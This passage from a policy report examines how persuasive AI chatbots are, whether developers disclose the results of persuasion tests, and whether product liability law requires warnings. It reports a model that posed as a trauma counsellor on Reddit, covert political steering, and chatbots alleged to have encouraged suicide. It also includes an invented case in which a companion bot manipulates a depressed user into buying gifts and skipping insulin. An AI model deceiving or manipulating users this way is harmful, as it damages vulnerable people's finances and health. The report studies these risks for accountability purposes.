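Lack of exposure explains part of this. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to the site to create more openings. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter the argument moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. The covert remarks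 may have been too brief, at about 54 words in a typical conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because people answered the questions immediately after it. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But fading doesn't explain most of the gap in the covert experiment, because the covert effect was still less than a third of the open one among users whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous day.

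Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10 and 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 voters texted. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, then performed worse than the polls had suggested. The election result is weak evidence, because advertisements don't involve conversation and many other things affect votes. The texting results are more informative, since they show that most voters never replied and so never saw the chatbots make an argument.

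*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Simon cites the paper's estimate that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest.

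Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests understate how persuasive AI can be. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its own tests. Linch puts the model at about the 98th percentile of real users in the live experiment, compared with the 78th in OpenAI's test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments while the Zurich researchers looked at whether forum members changed their minds. But the live model also lied about who it was, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. Most experimenters wouldn't allow this, so their tests leave out a tactic that fraudsters would use. However, people on ChangeMyView ask for arguments, so the model didn't have to win their attention.

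### What a score tells us about harm

A model's effect on a population depends on how many people have the relevant conversation and how far it moves each of them. Suppose one model moves people by 10 points and another by 14. If 1 user in 100 has the conversation, the average shift across all users is 0.10 points for the first model and 0.14 for the second. On a pension service where every customer has the conversation, the average shifts are 10 and 14, so choosing the more persuasive model makes a hundred times more difference there.

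This is why the covert experiment is more reassuring about elections than about the bank. A chatbot used to change someone's politics must usually wait for the subject to come up, but customers of an advice service raise the subject themselves, expect a recommendation, and stay for the details. These conditions are much closer to those of a laboratory experiment, so laboratory results are more likely to apply.

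It also matters whether the score measures opinions or actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed people's opinions of a petition most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects wasn't distinguishable from zero in either experiment (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second).

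Of the eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was one of the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. This may partly be because the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. Fifteen combinations and eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Even so, a bank that wants to know whether customers will move their money should ask for a test in which people move money.

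A measured score is therefore relevant to harm, but how relevant depends on how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will encounter the model. The same score could be a serious warning to a pension provider but nearly irrelevant to an election regulator.

### What only developers can see

Independent researchers usually have to wait until a model is released, and large experiments then take months. The expert study ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and the newest Claude model it tested was Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic was publishing results for Fable 5.1. A developer can test a model before release, while there is still time to change it. Some outsiders get early access, as they did to Claude Mythos Preview, but the public may learn little of what they find.

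Developers can also test helpful-only versions of their models. Outsiders don't need these much to study ordinary political arguments. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, no model refused to argue the side it was given. Access matters more for requests that released models decline, such as running a campaign to suppress voting. If a model refuses to write propaganda, outside researchers can't measure how well it would work. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards might find out before those researchers do.

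A company with a popular chatbot can experiment on the product itself by giving two versions to different users and comparing how many of them buy something, subscribe or come back. Velez and colleagues had to build a platform to do anything similar. They emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit 3,160 participants, and paid $4 for each week in which a participant held at least ten conversations. If everyone had qualified every week, those payments alone would have come to about $100,000. A developer could run the comparison by changing the chatbot's instructions for some of its existing users, although it might lose users as a result. Even the subtle steering in the Velez experiment made people less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

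The developer's greatest advantage is its record of real conversations, which shows how often people bring up a subject. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Outsiders know this because Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations and published the result. They can't run the same search for pensions or cancer treatment. Even the developer's transcripts rarely show whether a user later acted on the model's argument.

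Outsiders have a better chance of catching a chatbot that covertly steers its users, because the steering must appear in its replies. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers. This could work well for elections, where auditors know what to ask about. It would be harder to catch a company promoting one obscure investment, especially if it did so only in conversations with certain customers.

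### How large the gap is

Outsiders can close most of the gap for a modest sum when they are testing text conversations with a released model. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, repeating the invented pension study with 1,500 people and 20-minute sessions would cost £6,000 in pay, plus fees, staff time and the use of the model. A bank can afford this, and would have good reason to run the test even if the developer published its own, because the bank's instructions to the model may change the result. A customer can't afford it, and a small charity probably can't either.

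Outsiders may sometimes know more than the developer. xAI's report on Grok 4.20 includes only the word game, while independent researchers have measured the same model's effect on people. A duty to publish existing results would add little in such a case.

The gap between what developers and outsiders can find out is much wider before release, and for models without their safeguards. It is also wide on how often persuasive conversations happen, which much of the political risk depends on. A law that required only a laboratory score for each released model would mostly give outsiders information they could have bought for a few thousand pounds, though they would get it sooner and wouldn't each have to pay for the same experiment.

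## Would developers disclose without a law, and would a law make them test less?

A developer can keep its test results to itself, but customers may take its silence as a bad sign. If enough customers do, developers will publish without a law. A law that requires developers to disclose their results could also give them a reason not to test. Economists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly for ordinary products.

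### The market for lemons

The economics of hidden quality starts with George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. A lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose half the cars on sale are good, worth £10,000 to a buyer and £8,000 to the owner. The rest are lemons, worth £4,000 to a buyer and £3,000 to the owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, £7,000. At that price the owners of good cars would rather keep them, so only lemons stay on the market. Buyers work this out, and the price falls to £4,000.

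Something similar could happen with AI models. A cautious bank might pay extra for a model that won't push its customers into bad funds, but only if it can tell that model from the others. Otherwise, a developer that spent money making its model less manipulative would struggle to recover the cost. A credible test result would help both the bank and the developer, so the developer seems to have a reason to publish one.

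### Unravelling

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers in this position will reveal their quality. Suppose ten developers each have one model, and the models' risks run from 1, the safest, to 10. Each developer knows its own model's risk and can prove it. Buyers know the range of risks but not which model has which, and they pay less for a model they expect to be riskier.

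If all ten developers stay silent, buyers treat every model as average, with a risk of 5.5. The five safest developers therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the silent models are the five riskiest, with an average risk of 8, so developers 6 and 7 also gain by publishing.

| Developers still silent | Risk that buyers expect of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
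| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the riskiest developer stays silent, and buyers can infer its result. Economists call this unravelling. It needn't happen in stages, because developers and buyers who can follow the reasoning will act on its conclusion immediately. A disclosure law would then give buyers no new information.

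The argument depends on several conditions:

- Buyers know that the developer has tested its model.
- The developer can prove its result, and publishing costs it little.
- Buyers notice when a result is missing and conclude that it is bad.
- All buyers want the same kind of result, in this case a low one.
- The developer has a single result, so it can't pick the most flattering of several.

The last condition fails for any developer that tests thoroughly. A developer with results as varied as those of Google's nine studies could publish the three lowest and look open. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime costs but not the charts he left in the drawer.

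Sellers can also choose what kind of test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that when they do, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A statement that a model is "below the alert threshold" is a pass/fail result. In their analysis, a public authority could get more information to buyers by raising the standard for a pass. Each developer currently sets its own standard for persuasion tests.

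### When buyers can't tell who has tested

Unravelling also fails if a silent developer might have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that one reason managers withhold information, even when releasing it wouldn't hurt their company's earnings, is that investors can't be sure the managers have it.

A small model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all developers have tested. Let t be the average risk that buyers expect of a silent developer. A developer that has tested will publish if its risk is below t and stay silent if it is above. The silent developers are then of two kinds:

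- Those that haven't tested. They are 1/2 of all developers, and their average risk is 1/2.
- Those that have tested and found a risk above t. They are (1 − t)/2 of all developers, and their average risk is (1 + t)/2.

To get the average risk of the whole silent group, multiply each share by its average risk, add the two products, and divide by the group's total share:

[1/2 × 1/2 + (1 − t)/2 × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [1/2 + (1 − t)/2] = (2 − t²) ÷ (4 − 2t)

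If buyers reason correctly, this average is the risk they expect, so it must equal t. That gives 2 − t² = 4t − 2t², or t² − 4t + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

So 41% of the developers that have tested stay silent. If a silent developer's model has a risk of 0.95, buyers treat it as 0.59, because they can't tell which silent developers are withholding results. About 71% of silent developers have no results to report. This slightly hurts those developers, since their average risk is 0.5 and buyers assume 0.59.

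Unravelling returns as more developers test, but slowly. If a share p of developers has tested, the same steps give t = (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p. When 90% have tested, the riskiest 24% of those still stay silent, and when 99% have tested, the riskiest 9% do.

Outsiders often can't tell which AI developers have tested how persuasive their models are. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework but said it would keep studying it, so if it says nothing about a new model's persuasiveness, it may have no results or bad ones. Google publishes manipulation results, so customers would have more reason to be suspicious if it released a model without mentioning manipulation.

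### High scores that attract customers

In these examples every buyer wants a low score, but an advertising agency, a charity or a political campaign may want the most persuasive model it can get. If such customers dominated the market, unravelling would start with the developers of the most persuasive models, who would publish their scores first. Customers would then assume that a developer that published nothing had a less persuasive model.

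Developers may disclose nothing if some customers want a persuasive model and others fear one. Suppose customers expect a model to score s on a persuasion scale from 0 to 1, and its developer earns s from those who want persuasion and 1 − s from those who fear it. Its total income is s + (1 − s) = 1, whatever the score. The developer gains nothing by publishing the score, so it won't publish if doing so costs anything, even though every customer would like to know the result. Real markets won't balance so exactly, but a developer with both kinds of customer has less to gain from publishing than the ten developers in the example.

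Customers' differing tastes can also stop unravelling through price competition. In a model by the economist Joseph Hotz and a colleague, even a firm with a high-quality product may choose not to disclose its quality when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers respond more to price. Firms then have to compete harder and earn less.

A developer with a sales team can privately show a high persuasion score to an advertising agency and say nothing about it to a cautious bank. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, analysed a company whose product may have a harmful effect that only some customers know to ask about. The company is less likely to disclose when more customers are unaware of the effect. It discloses more if it can inform the aware customers without telling the others. Market pressure might therefore lead developers to share persuasion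 scores with large business customers but with nobody else.

In the pension example, this would be little help to the bank's customers. The bank chooses and pays for the model, but the customers lose money if the model persuades them to choose the expensive fund. If the bank earns more from that fund, it may prefer the model with the higher persuasiveness score.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

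Even when the other conditions hold, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The players who knew the number revealed it when it was favourable and hid it when it wasn't. Many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and got feedback.

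Suppose the buyers in the ten-developer example treat every silent developer as average. Developers 1 to 5 publish, as before, but 6 to 10 stay silent, and the process stops there. The buyers can't tell the riskier models apart.

Guessers in the game could learn from feedback, but someone who moves a pension after talking to a chatbot may wait decades to find out whether it was a mistake. Even then, they may not connect the loss with the conversation. A bank's compliance staff should do better than that customer, because they can ask a developer directly whether it has run a persuasion test.

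An experiment with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI* suggests that feedback may not be enough. For each of 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while the researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time. After every decision, participants learned whether it had been right.

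For some groups, nine of the ten systems were bad, and one picked at random would give the right answer less than a quarter of the time. In the groups that got no information or only partial information about the systems, participants still handed over about a third of their decisions. They also underestimated how many of the systems were bad, and their estimates didn't improve much with experience. In Akerlof's market, buyers who can't judge quality lower their offers until the good sellers leave. These participants couldn't bargain, but they could have stopped using the systems, and many didn't. A developer with a bad model may therefore lose less by staying silent than the theory predicts.

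A simple label showing each system's accuracy score helped people choose better systems, though they used AI about as often as people who didn't see the label. The score exposed two-thirds of the bad systems, but the rest still looked good. Earnings rose clearly with the label when three or six of the ten systems were bad, but not when nine were. Another group got full information and could identify a good system every time. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, so some people will ignore even perfect disclosure.

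This experiment is evidence about how people use disclosed information, but not about whether sellers would volunteer it, because the researchers decided what participants saw. The experiment also concerned accuracy, which everybody wants more of.

Companies' statements to investors suggest that, in practice, they disclose selectively. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Some of those companies may have had no bad news to report, so the figure doesn't show how much they withheld. But fear of how investors would interpret silence doesn't seem to be making companies disclose everything.

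### How a disclosure law could reduce testing

If a law required developers to publish every persuasion test they run, a developer could comply by running none. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985 for tests that cost nothing, and Steven Shavell analysed it in 1994 for tests that sellers have to pay for.

In a simple example, customers will pay 100 for a model they know is safe, 40 for one they know is risky, and 70 for one nobody has tested. A model is equally likely to be safe or risky, and a test costs 5.

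Without a law, a developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Suppose a test costs 5 and is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. Customers pay 100 to a developer that publishes a good result and, at first, 70 to one that publishes nothing. A developer that tests gets an average of 85, or 80 after the cost of the test. It would get only 70 without testing, so all developers test. Customers then realise that any silent developer must be hiding a bad result, and they pay it only 40. Testing now brings in an average of 70, or 65 after the cost, but developers all keep testing because one that stopped would get only 40.

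With the law, customers can believe a developer that says it has no results, so they pay 70. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds. It gets 100 or 40, which also averages 70, but the cost of testing reduces that to 65, so it does better by not testing.

| | Income if it tests | Income if it doesn't | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure law | 65 | 40 | Tests |
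| Duty to publish any results | 65 | 70 | Doesn't test |

The law was meant to make the developer disclose its tests, but it leads the developer to stop testing. The developer also ends up better off, with 70 instead of 65, because it no longer has to pay for a test to avoid suspicion. Developers might therefore support such a law, and their support would not show that it is working.

Requiring developers to announce only that they had run a test, and not the result, would leave them with the same reason not to test. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye shows that a firm discloses more when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. Developers that announced a test would therefore be under more pressure to disclose the result, while a developer that never tested could prove that it had no result to hide.

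### How serious is the objection?

The example assumes that customers always interpret a developer's silence correctly and that every developer faces the same small cost of testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed a more general case in which the cost differs from firm to firm and customers can't see who has tested. A disclosure law still reduces testing, but doesn't end it, because a firm that must reveal the risk can use what it learns to set a better price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so too few firms test.

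Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a disclosure law can leave society better or worse off. With the law, customers hear the bad results as well as the good ones, and they don't undervalue untested products. Without it, more firms test, so customers hear more good results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when one advantage outweighs the other.

For persuasion, requiring disclosure is probably better on balance. A regulator mostly wants to know which models are dangerous. Developers run more tests without a law, but they publish only the good results, and the regulator can't tell those who withhold bad results from those who never tested.

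The objection is also weaker if a developer can act on the test results. Suppose the developer in the example can repair a risky model for 20 and then sell it for 100. Under the law, if it tests, it earns 100 half the time and 80 the other half, which averages 85 after paying for the test. If it doesn't test, it still earns 70, so it tests despite having to publish. Developers may be able to make this kind of repair for persuasion, since post-training can change how persuasive a model is, but they may not want to if customers prefer a persuasive model.

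Now suppose customers are trusting, like many of the guessers in Jin and colleagues' game, and always pay 70 for a model with no disclosed test results. Without a law, developers test and hide the bad results, so these customers pay 70 for models worth only 40. With the law, nobody tests, and 70 is a fair price for an untested model. The law protects customers from overpaying, but it also stops the testing, so nobody knows which models are risky, including the developers who might have fixed them.

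There is little direct evidence on how AI developers would react to a disclosure law. OpenAI may have removed its persuasion category to avoid finding out how persuasive its models are, although it gave a different reason. But a developer may want the test results for its own purposes, such as improving a product that sells things.

### A duty to test

The law could require developers to test as well as publish, as drug regulators do with clinical trials. In the example, every developer would then earn 65 on average, and customers would know which models were risky. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can perfectly control how much firms test. They doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about products and what tests cost.

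A firm that has passed a legally required test still has the same reason as before not to test further. American safety rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't measure how poisonous the smoke is.

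A required persuasion test would leave similar gaps. If the law required a ten-minute text conversation about public policy, developers could stay ignorant about voice, AI agents, conversations that continue for months, and other subjects such as investments, which Google's release test left out. A regulator could change the required test from year to year, but it would need staff who understood the research.

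Cost is a smaller problem for large companies. At £12 an hour, 20-minute sessions for everyone in Google's nine studies would cost about £40,000 in participant pay. Repeating them every month to keep up with changes in post-training would cost nearly £500,000 a year in pay alone. Google could easily afford that, but a small company that adapts an open model could not. Exempting small companies, however, would leave a gap in disclosure, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

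*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for making developers produce records of risk that outsiders can examine. Without such a requirement, developers have an incentive to suppress evidence of danger, and the information they volunteer tends to make them look good. With it, courts and the public could compare how well companies manage risk, and companies might compete to do better. Polinsky and Shavell also hold that firms avoid knowledge that could hurt them. Unlike the law in their model, the proposed law would make developers create the record.

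A company can comply with such a law and still keep outsiders poorly informed. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways firms do this: they influence what research takes place and how, control who sees the results, shape how credible the evidence seems, and avoid acknowledging risks. A duty to publish mainly affects who sees the results, while a duty to test also affects what research takes place. But a developer that designs its own test can still choose an easy one. xAI's word game shows how little a published test may reveal, whatever the reason for choosing it.

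Ezell and Bucknall consider several remedies, including compulsory experiments, risk assessments by outsiders, and protection for whistleblowers. Outside assessment suits persuasion well because independent researchers already know how to run the experiments and mainly lack early access to the models. If they ran the required test, the developer could not avoid the result or choose a convenient method. Ezell and Bucknall also consider expanding legal privileges, which could let a company investigate a danger with less fear that its findings will be used against it in court. Liability for dangers that a company should have discovered would instead encourage testing by increasing the legal risk of not investigating.

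Penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who must pay damages to buyers if he is caught withholding what he knows about an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages were higher or he was more likely to be caught. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for the asset when the seller stays silent. A fine paid to the state wouldn't reassure buyers in this way.

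The regulator must also find out that a hidden result exists. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state sometimes can, by demanding documents and making people testify under oath. A duty to test is easier to enforce than a duty to publish existing results, because a developer that must test breaks the law if it files no report, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone ran the experiment.

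## Does product liability law already require a warning?

American law requires companies to warn people about dangerous products. If that duty covers AI models, a developer that knows its model can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves may have to warn those people even without a new disclosure law.

The duty to warn is part of product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Each US state has its own version, but many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1997 summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe".

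An invented case shows how each part of the duty might apply to persuasion. A developer tests its model as a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner. For four weeks, 1,000 adults with recent depression talk to it every day. Half get a version instructed to deepen their attachment and sell them virtual gifts, and the other half get a version without those instructions. People in the first group spend $48 on average, compared with $12 in the second. In the first group, 20% skip prescribed medication for several days, compared with 8% in the second.

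The developer tells nobody and licenses the model to a start-up, which gives it similar instructions and puts it in a companion app. Dana, who has depression and diabetes, uses the app for six months and spends $2,400 on gifts. Her companion keeps praising her for not needing insulin, so she stops taking it and ends up in intensive care. She sues both companies, neither of which had warned her.

### What the developer should have known

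Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when doctors told him that he had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling asbestos dust. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). The judges held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with the science, and courts presume that it knows what researchers have published. It must also test its product, more thoroughly the greater the danger. None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers.

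This part of Dana's claim is easy to prove because the developer itself measured the danger. But a developer that had never run the study couldn't simply plead ignorance. Under the rule in Borel's case, a court would presume that xAI knows about the independent experiments on thousands of people, even though its only published manipulation test for Grok 4.20 is a word game.

Those experiments may not be enough, because most of them measured political opinions, petition signatures or small donations. A developer could argue that they didn't make it foreseeable that a companion would talk someone out of taking insulin, and that Google's model was least effective on health in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. For there to be a duty to warn, the danger must at least have been discoverable. In a 1991 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court let manufacturers defend themselves with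 evidence that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk. Dana would have to prove what a reasonable test would have found, although nobody had run one. A developer therefore still has some reason not to test, but less than if courts considered only what it knew.

Developers may also learn about a danger after they have released a model. Under section 10 of the Restatement, which not every state follows, a seller must warn existing customers if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on four conditions:

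- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet for a secondhand toaster but easy for an app, because the start-up has an account for every user and can show a message at the next login. The developer may not know who the users are, but it can contact the start-up.

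### Dangers that everyone knows about

Sellers don't have to warn people about obvious dangers. The start-up could argue that everyone knows a chatbot friend may influence them.

The asbestos manufacturers made a similar argument, but the Fifth Circuit refused to rule that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. Borel had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates thought it dissolved in the lungs. Similarly, Dana may have known that her companion could flatter her into buying a gift, but not that it made similar users two and a half times as likely to skip their medication.

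### Is a model a product?

Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. A mother sued the maker of a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost because the harm she alleged came from the ideas the game expressed.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested how far this reasoning protects chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*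 (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as extending to chatbots the approach courts had taken to social media.

Persuasive capability is hard to place on either side of that line because it results from how a developer trains a model but affects people only through what the model writes. If Dana complained about the message that praised her for not needing insulin, the companies would call it expression. Her lawyers would do better to rely on the study's finding that the instructions made the model more dangerous across a thousand people and many different conversations, which looks more like a design defect.

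Dana could also sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on whether the model is a product. Conway allowed Garcia's negligence claim to go ahead because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

### Is a changed belief an injury?

Dana has a product liability claim only if she suffered a kind of harm the law covers. If the companion had merely convinced her that her doctor was a fool, she couldn't sue, however manipulative it had been. The law doesn't compensate people for the manipulation itself, which El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm.

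Her time in intensive care is plainly an injury. The $2,400 is harder to recover, because purely financial losses generally fall under contract and consumer protection law, not product liability. Garcia also sued under a Florida law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and Conway let that claim proceed too. That claim was about characters that insisted they were real people, so Dana would need to find a similar deception in how the app sold its gifts.

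The same limit would defeat most claims by the bank customers in the invented pension study, because they lost money but nobody was physically hurt. Much of what developers measure in persuasion tests, such as changes in opinions, donations and investments, would not count as an injury under this law, however large the change.

### Who should have warned Dana?

The developer will say that it supplied only a component and that the start-up made the app. Google took this position in Garcia's case. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, and that Google supplied technology and computing power for the app. A Google spokesperson denied that the company made the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

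Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway ruled that Garcia's allegations were sufficient. She noted that it wouldn't have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

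Dana's developer is more closely involved than that, because it supplied the model itself. It could still argue that the model was sound and that the start-up's instructions made it dangerous. The study weakens this defence, because in it the developer gave the model similar instructions and saw the results.

Even if the developer has a duty to warn, warning the start-up instead of Dana may be enough. Drug makers can usually warn doctors and rely on them to tell patients. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, reports that Utah's Supreme Court has extended this rule beyond drugs. Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the manufacturer could practically warn users itself.

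A doctor has a professional duty to the patient, but the start-up makes money when lonely people buy gifts, so a developer could hardly assume that the start-up would tell them about the study. In Borel's case, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer's warning must be reasonably calculated to reach the people at risk, and that the presence of an intermediary doesn't by itself remove this duty. But it added that a manufacturer generally isn't liable if it warns an intermediary who then deliberately ignores the danger.

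The developer might therefore protect itself by clearly describing the danger to the start-up and requiring the start-up, by contract, to warn users. The start-up would then have the information it needs, but regulators, researchers and rival deployers might never see it.

### Would a warning have made a difference?

One of the two things Dana has to prove about causation is that the model's behaviour led her to stop taking insulin. In a civil case, she must show that this is more likely than not.

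The developer's study would help Dana. Of every 100 people who talked to the version with the harmful instructions, 20 skipped medication, compared with 8 of every 100 in the comparison group. The instructions therefore account for about 12 of the 20. If they never stopped anyone from skipping medication, and if Dana is typical of these people, the chance that they caused her to skip hers is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. If the comparison group's figure had been 12 instead of 8, the chance would have been 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, and the study would have helped the defence. American courts differ on how much weight to give such figures without evidence about the individual, but Dana couldn't make the calculation without the study.

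The claimant must also show that a warning would have prevented the injury. Borel testified that he would have left the job if he had known how dangerous the dust was. Many courts presume that the claimant would have heeded an adequate warning unless the seller proves otherwise. In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, Geistfeld criticised a draft of the Restatement for requiring claimants to prove that they would have heeded the warning. He argued that without the presumption, sellers would have too little incentive to warn about risks they can't remove.

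Suppose a warning would prevent 10 of every 100 injuries a product causes. None of the 100 injured people could show that the warning would probably have prevented their own injury, so without the presumption the seller would owe nothing for leaving it out, even for the 10 injuries it would have prevented.

The start-up could try to rebut the presumption if its records showed that Dana closed every notice within a second. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, claimants can't win on a missing warning if they didn't read the warnings the product carried or already knew the risk. The defendants in Garcia's case argued that she had to allege that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology, but Conway found no authority for this. It was enough at this stage that Garcia had alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. A warning can therefore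 work through someone other than the user, such as a parent, although this argument would be less likely to help an adult who lives alone.

A general notice that "AI companions can influence your decisions" probably wouldn't have helped Dana much. She needed to know that her companion might discourage her from taking medicine, and what to do if it did. Two law professors, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, propose requiring claimants to identify a reasonable alternative warning. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, finds the proposal persuasive. Dana's lawyers could identify such a warning more easily if they had seen the study.

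Courts also have to consider the drawbacks of too many warnings. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, points out that leaving out a warning can easily look negligent because adding one costs so little, but that many warnings may confuse people or make them stop paying attention. An AI companion can discuss almost anything, so a developer that tried to warn about every possible bad influence would produce a list that few people would read.

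### The lawsuits over chatbots

No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must when deciding whether a case can proceed, so Garcia didn't have to prove that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Other judges may follow the decision, but they don't have to.

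The decision also shows that a company's own research can become evidence against it. Garcia accused Google of helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product, a claim that required her to show that Google actually knew about the defect. She alleged that internal Google reports had revealed the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that she said Character.AI was built on. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that Google knew about the defect.

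In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide in April 2025. They sued that August, claiming that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn users. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. A company could learn from such flags that one identifiable user is in danger, whereas a persuasion test shows how a model affects a group. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

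In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that families it represents had filed three new cases against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

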